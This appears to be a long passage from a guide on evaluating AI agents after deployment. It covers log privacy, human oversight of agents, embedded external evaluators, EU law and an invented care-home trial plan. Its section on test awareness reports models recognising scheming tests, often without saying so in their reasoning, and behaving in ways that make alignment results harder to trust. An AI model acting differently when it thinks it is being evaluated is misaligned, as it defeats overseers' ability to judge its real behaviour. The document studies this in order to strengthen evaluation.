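Users may put medical details, passwords or complaints about their manager into a conversation, so evaluators need to limit who reads it. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and used ChatGPT conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, so their results may not apply to use at work.

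Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) went further. Software classified the interactions, and researchers saw only totals and groups of similar cases. Excluding groups with too few customers protected people doing something unusual, but it also hid unusual dangers. If only three customers let an agent move chemicals around a laboratory, the analysis might never show it. A separate automatic search for serious harm, with strict rules about who may read the results, would catch some of these cases.

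Researchers who can't read the conversations also have trouble checking the classifier. It labeled 73% of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models as having some human involvement. Where Anthropic could check, the classifier sometimes found human involvement when there was none, so the company treats such figures as upper limits. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Anthropic could not see what happened in its customers' systems, so it could not rule out that some of these were tests.

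The study's section on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows why evaluators need to observe use after release. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users and the product were changing as well as the model. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic thinks the new users may partly explain the drop.

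People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had reached 750. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the figures compare different people. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. As with the rabbit-shaped home robot, the evaluator has to compare each person's later behaviour with their own earlier behaviour. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000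 people up to April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the study is better suited to describing typical sessions than to tracking how individuals change.

### Observed people and test-aware models

Care staff may behave differently while a researcher is watching, but they often relax as they get used to it. So an evaluator can have an observer spend two weeks in the home before recording anything.

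This does not work for test awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being evaluated. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones cannot get used to an observer, and further training may make it better at recognising tests. In one large training run, for example, signs of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

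Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated, and searched that reasoning for thoughts about how somebody might be overseeing or scoring the model. The table compares real conversations, replayed ones and tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers.

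| | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoned about oversight or scoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

In the first two rows, the model could identify practically every scheming test when asked, but mentioned being evaluated in only about a quarter of them. It may have noticed in other cases without saying so, which means an evaluator can't get rid of the problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions the test.

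Awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behaviour, but OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In Anthropic's November 2026 assessment, Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result.

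If a model behaves better in a constructed test than in real use, it may have recognized the test, but the difference in tasks could also be the reason. Evaluators can learn more by keeping the task the same and removing the clues that it is a test, much as the Australian researchers kept the seal and disabled its robotics. Williams and colleagues found that the model they studied relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replay avoids most of these because the requests come from real people. Constructed tests are still necessary for dangerous situations that almost never occur in the logs, but evaluators should not report the results as the rate to expect in ordinary use.

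### Who may look inside

Most of these procedures require logs, unreleased versions or both, which the developer controls. Testing only the finished model also misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's own procedures.

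In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with internal tools. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of why the right to disclose redactions matters. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Because METR could disclose the redactions, readers at least know that they have to rely on its judgement for much of the argument.

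In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Any evaluator who depends on a developer for data could publish a similar list.

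Critics object most to the limits on informal contact. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

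The care-home studies support the critics on this point. Felding found out what happened to the Danish home's robots by spending weeks there, talking to whoever was on shift and looking in closets. If the manager had chosen whom she could interview, she might have heard about two working PAROs. Restrictions on publishing can be reasonable because some information is dangerous or commercially sensitive, but restrictions on whom an assessor may talk to can prevent the assessor from learning about a problem at all.

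*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. That would suit systems that change every few months better than a single six-week visit. But more frequent visits would not show an employer whether an agent helps its staff. According to the OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. An employer still needs its own field trial, and should ask the developer for advance notice of updates and a usable copy of its own logs.

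### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a written plan for post-market monitoring and to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. An agent that only sorts a company's email would probably not count as high-risk, so a company may have no duty under these articles to evaluate it.

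The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to track and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

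The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers methods but can't compel companies to use them. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring after release, including ways to collect users' feedback and to take a system out of service. ARIA, a NIST programme that began in 2024, combines tests of the model, attempts to provoke failures, and field testing, in which people use the application under realistic conditions. Comparing the three can show which problems appear only when ordinary users are involved.

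The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems also require organisations that use them to monitor them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A rolling trial may need logs from a year ago to compare versions, so the evaluator should arrange longer storage before the trial begins and tell users how long the logs will be kept.

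## A worked plan: testing a note-writing agent in a group of care homes

The care group, agent, vendor, numbers and results in this section are invented. Staff in the group's 44 homes type care notes and shift handovers at shared office computers. A vendor offers an AI agent that listens to a care worker's spoken account, looks up the resident's record and drafts the notes and handovers. The vendor claims this saves 12 minutes per shift. The managers have weighed the licence fee against wages and would buy the agent if it saved at least 8 minutes net per shift.

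The vendor's claim is plausible. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 52 nurses in 14 German care homes. Observers timed the nurses before they began dictating notes to an AI app, and again about eight weeks after. Time spent on notes fell by 15 minutes per morning shift (95% interval 8.2 to 21.8), or about 28%. But the study had no comparison homes, and the lead author and all the observers worked for the app's developer. Ronquillo (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, points out that nobody knows whether the saving lasts beyond eight weeks. The nurses' own answers implied a saving of 31 minutes, about twice what the observers measured, so the care group should not rely on asking staff how much time they saved.

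### Outcome and comparison group

The primary outcome is the total staff time spent on notes per shift. Like the German observers, the care group counts time spent walking to the office, waiting for a computer and logging in, as well as writing. It also counts time spent checking drafts, repairing failed or wrong ones, and helping colleagues use the agent. The main measure of harm is the number of serious errors in signed notes, meaning errors that could badly hurt a resident if the next shift acted on them, such as a wrong insulin dose or an unrecorded fall.

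The comparison homes get note templates and ordinary dictation software on a phone, because some of the time saved in Germany may have come from speaking instead of typing, or from not having to walk to the office.

### How many homes

Time spent on notes varies a lot, because one shift may include a fall and a hospital admission and the next neither. The evaluator assumes a standard deviation of 30 minutes and wants an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 8 minutes at the 5% significance level:

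staff per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 8² ≈ 221

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 20 staff per home and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each group needs 431 staff, or 22 homes. If the ICC were 0.10, each group would need 33 homes. The ICC of 0.05 is a guess, which the evaluator can check against the baseline measurements before assigning homes to groups.

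With 22 homes per group, the 95% interval will extend about 5.5 minutes either side of the estimate. The managers agree on three responses before the trial:

- If the estimated saving is at least 8 minutes, they buy the agent, provided it has met the safety rules.
- If the estimate is between 2.5 and 8 minutes, the interval still includes 8, so they negotiate a lower price or extend the trial.
- If the estimate is below 2.5 minutes, the whole interval is below 8 and they do not buy.

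The managers have about a 92% chance of buying the agent if the true net saving is 12 minutes, and under a 1% chance if it is 1.2 minutes. They might have preferred to buy only if the whole interval was above 8 minutes, but they would then need about 87 homes per group to have an 80% chance of buying when the true saving is 12 minutes.

### Why not give every home the agent in turn?

Some home managers object to waiting half a year for the agent. They suggest a staggered introduction, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial. All 44 homes would begin without the agent, and four waves of 11 would then switch to it in random order. The evaluator would measure every home in five periods, one before the first switch and one after each switch.

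This design may make homes more willing to join, because they know they will get the agent. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) accept this as a possible justification in *Reflection on modern methods*. The design can also need fewer homes, because each one provides its own comparison. On the simplest assumptions, including that the agent has its full effect at once and keeps it, 16 homes would be enough, though their staff would have to record their time in all five periods.

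The main difficulty is that measurements without the agent come from earlier in the year, on average, than measurements with it. If a flu outbreak in the last two periods lengthens everyone's notes, the agent looks worse than it is. Analysts try to subtract such trends, usually by assuming they are the same in every home. Hemming and Taljaard warn that this assumption is riskiest with a few dissimilar homes, so the 16-home version would be cheaper but easier to get wrong.

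The standard analysis also assumes that the agent's effect stays constant after each switch. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what happens if it does not. The analysis then produces a weighted sum of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on, and some of the weights can be negative. For four waves, 20 measurements per home in each period and an ICC of 0.05, their formula gives weights of about 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15. Suppose the agent saves 3.3 minutes in a home's first period of use, then 2.6, 1.9 and 1.2. The expected result is:

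0.90 × 3.3 + 0.30 × 2.6 − 0.05 × 1.9 − 0.15 × 1.2 ≈ 3.5 minutes

The true average is 2.25 minutes, and the saving was never as high as 3.5 minutes. Managers would read this as a steady saving, when it had fallen by almost two-thirds.

If staff learn slowly and the saving grows over time, the estimate will instead be too low. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) calculated the bias from treating a delayed or gradual effect as immediate, and it often exceeded 100%. A downward bias that large makes a helpful system look harmful.

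Analysts can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of use, as Kenny and colleagues propose. But an agent's effect can also change on a particular date, such as when the vendor updates it. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that an analysis built for one kind of change can give badly misleading results when the other occurs, and can even make a benefit look like a harm. A note-writing agent's effect is likely to change in both ways, because staff may tire of the agent while the vendor keeps improving it.

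The staggered design is also weakest on long-term use, which matters most to the managers, because the last period has no homes left to compare against. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* suggests that staggered trials may be better described as before-and-after studies in which sites start in random order.

This care group has not decided whether to buy the agent, so it gives it to 22 homes chosen at random and compares them with the other 22 over the same weeks. It promises the comparison homes the agent after week 26 if the trial supports buying it. Hemming and Taljaard recommend considering this kind of waiting list before a staggered introduction, although some homes may still find it less attractive than getting the agent during the trial. A staggered introduction would be a good choice if the group had already signed the contract and could train only 11 homes at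 a time. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls that design valid when a phased rollout is inevitable, and better than most evaluations without randomisation.

### The calendar

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| −12 to −5 | The evaluator registers the plan, explains it to staff and residents, and tests the Wi-Fi in all 44 homes |
| −4 to −1 | In each home, 20 staff record their note-writing time on one randomly chosen shift; the evaluator then assigns homes to groups by lot |
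| 1 to 2 | Both groups receive their software and training; nobody measures the outcome |
| 3 to 6 | Staff record their time for the first comparison |
| 7 to 22 | Homes use the software as they like, while the evaluator collects logs and nurses review samples of notes |
| 23 to 26 | Staff record their time for the final comparison, on which the decision depends |

The vendor's trainers leave after week 2. After that, staff can get help only from a colleague in the same care home or from the helpdesk that any customer can call. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes a similar arrangement in a Melbourne hospital. A vendor representative helped staff for a week, the researchers excluded that week's data, and nobody from the vendor contacted the department during the next four weeks.

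Training takes staff time even though it falls outside the measured weeks. Half an hour per person, spread over the roughly 100 shifts each person works in 26 weeks, is about 0.3 minutes per shift. The evaluator reports this figure separately because the homes will not have to repeat all of the training every six months.

### Logs and shadowed shifts

For each note, the log keeps a transcript of the care worker's words, the agent's draft and the signed version, as the Melbourne researchers did. The evaluator compares the draft with the signed note to see what staff corrected, and compares both with the transcript to see what the agent left out or made up and whether staff noticed. The log also records the time, the agent's software version and whether staff abandoned the draft. Because the logs contain residents' medical details, the evaluator decides before the trial who may read them and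 when to delete them.

The log does not record every repair. For example, a night nurse may have to phone a colleague at home because a handover doesn't say whether a resident has eaten, and that call should count too. Staff therefore keep a short diary of the time they spend on repairs and on helping colleagues.

Observers independent of the vendor check the diaries by shadowing two shifts in each home during weeks 23 to 26, including some nights and weekends. The comparison is unaffected if staff in both groups forget to record 3 minutes per shift. But if only staff using the agent forget, the diaries overstate the time it saves by 3 minutes per shift, and the evaluator should correct the result.

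### Rules for version changes

The vendor must give two weeks' notice before changing the model, its instructions or the records it can consult, but may make urgent safety fixes immediately. Until week 16, the vendor releases other updates to all 22 agent homes on the same day. After that, it holds them until the trial ends. If the vendor cannot hold back a new model, the evaluator postpones the final measurement in both groups until staff have used that model for six weeks.

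The plan has to include these rules from the start. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) notes that changes to a system during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol provides for them. The contract also forbids the vendor from retraining the agent between numbered versions, because otherwise two notes labelled with the same version could come from agents that behave differently.

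### Stopping rules

A nurse, a pharmacist and a statistician from outside the care group and the vendor form a safety panel. The evaluator and the panel agree on these rules:

- If a drafted note contributes to serious harm, the care group switches off the agent in all 22 homes that day, because every copy may have the same fault. It stays off until the panel is satisfied that the vendor has fixed the cause.
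- In weeks 6, 11, 16 and 21, nurses check 150 signed notes from the agent homes against the transcripts and residents' records. Two serious errors in one sample also lead to a pause. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, each sample has about an 80% chance of triggering the rule. If the rate is 0.5%, the chance is about 17%.
- After week 6, the panel looks once at staff time. It stops the trial only if staff in the agent homes are clearly spending longer on notes than those in the comparison homes.
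- A home may stop using the agent at any time, but its staff continue to record their time and the evaluator still counts it as an agent home.

The panel does not stop the trial for a good early result, because use may be highest while the agent is new. In a staggered trial, an early look would be even less informative, since only 11 of the 44 homes would have the agent after the first switch. *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2018) mentions this imbalance and lists practical reasons for stopping, such as homes ignoring the schedule or outcome data failing to arrive. If more than a quarter of the forms are missing after week 6, the evaluator has to fix this before continuing.

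Suppose the nurses find no serious errors in the four samples, 600 notes in total. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. If staff sign 8,000 drafted notes a week, that could mean up to 40 serious errors. The limit is higher if errors cluster in a few homes. The nurses also check 600 notes from the comparison homes, because people make mistakes without an agent too. If those contain no serious errors either, nobody can say which set of notes is safer. A care group that buys the agent should therefore keep checking samples.

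### The result

When staff use the agent, it saves them 12 minutes of writing per shift, as the vendor claimed. But they spend 5 minutes checking its drafts and 1 minute fixing them, so the net saving is 6 minutes. Supporting the agent takes two hours a week more than supporting the comparison software. Spread over the 80 shifts staff work in each home per week, that adds 1.5 minutes per shift, including shifts when nobody uses the agent.

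| | Weeks 3–6 | Weeks 23–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shifts on which staff use the agent | 80% | 45% |
| Saving on those shifts, after checking and repair | 6.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Saving averaged over all shifts | 4.8 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Cost of support per shift | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Net saving per shift | 3.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 95% interval for the net saving | −2.2 to 8.8 | −4.3 to 6.7 |

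The managers should not buy the agent on these terms. The final interval runs from a small loss of time to a modest saving, and it excludes the 8 minutes they require. If the trial had ended in week 6, the interval would still have included 8 minutes, and the managers might have spent months negotiating over a benefit that was already shrinking.

The vendor may offer more training to bring use back up, but that would not be enough. Even if staff used the agent on every shift, the net saving would be 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 minutes. Halving the checking time as well would raise it to 7 minutes. To reach 8, the vendor would also have to cut repairs or support, and staff would have to keep using the agent on almost every shift. Telling staff to check less would improve the figures at once, but it would let more errors into the notes.

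Five minutes of checking is a pessimistic assumption. The German nurses spent only about a minute and a half per shift reviewing entries, up from 0.8 minutes before the app. But they were mainly reviewing what they had just dictated, while the hypothetical agent in this plan adds details from residents' records that staff then have to look up. A buyer should measure checking time for the product they are considering.

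The managers could buy the agent at a much lower price. If their 8-minute requirement is the licence fee converted into staff time, a saving of 1.2 minutes justifies about 15% of the fee, and the true saving may be zero. If they consider buying the agent just for the three or four homes with the best results, they should first check whether the savings continue for another few months, because some of those homes probably did well by luck.

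The comparison homes can keep their templates and dictation. The trial does not show how much time these save compared with typing, because no group kept typing. The fall in note-writing time since baseline gives a rough estimate, but it has the same weakness as the German study.

### Reporting the trial

The care group should publish the result even though it is disappointing, since other homes will hear the same 12-minute claim. CONSORT is the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, and its current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the previous version. The evaluator should therefore use both lists, along with the CONSORT extension for cluster-randomised trials.

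For this trial, the most useful CONSORT-AI items ask for:

- the version of the agent, and what changed and why if the vendor updated it;
- what happened when a recording was too poor to use;
- the skills and training that staff needed;
- how drafts became signed notes;
- the agent's errors and how the evaluator found them;
- whether other people can get access to the agent.

Researchers often don't report which version of an AI system they tested. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial met 90% of the guideline's recommendations, but the version was among the items that reports consistently omitted. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested.

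CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that keep learning during use, because in 2020 its developers knew of no real examples in healthcare. It also has no item on cost or staff time, so a report could follow it closely and still omit the two hours of weekly support. The care group should publish the table of minutes above with the completed checklist.

### A smaller version for two homes

An organisation with only two homes cannot run this trial. If it gave the agent to one home and dictation to the other, any difference could come from the homes themselves, perhaps because one has a better manager or sicker residents.

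A better plan is for the homes to swap systems. The organisation draws lots to decide which home uses the agent for the first eight weeks, while the other uses templates and dictation. Then they switch for another eight weeks. For the next 12 weeks, staff in both homes can choose either system, and the logs record which one they use when nobody is asking them to use the agent. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for reporting trials in which groups swap.

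Even this plan gives only a rough estimate of the saving. With 20 staff per home each recording one shift in each of the first two phases, the 95% interval would extend about 13 minutes on either side of the estimate, even if all the differences between the homes cancelled out. Recording more shifts would narrow the interval, but it could not show whether a third home would get the same result. Staff may also carry habits from the agent into the dictation phase. The safety evidence would be weak too, since finding no serious errors in 100 notes is consistent with a serious-error rate of 3%.

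The organisation should therefore treat the trial as an early evaluation and report it under DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues for small studies of AI that supports real care decisions. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It makes a comparison group optional and includes the system's users as participants, so a report should describe the staff as well as the residents. It also allows developers to improve a system during an early study if they do so safely and the report explains the changes.

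Two homes can still provide enough evidence to reject a poor product. Checking time is easier to measure than total note-writing time because it varies much less from shift to shift. If it averages 5 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, then 20 shadowed shifts give an interval of about 3.6 to 6.4 minutes. Even if the managers accept the vendor's figure of 12 minutes and use the lowest plausible checking time, the saving is only 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 minutes. Subtracting 1 minute for repairs and 1.5 for support leaves 5.9, below the 8 they need. If the result is above 8, the managers could sign a contract they can cancel monthly and keep recording use and checking time.
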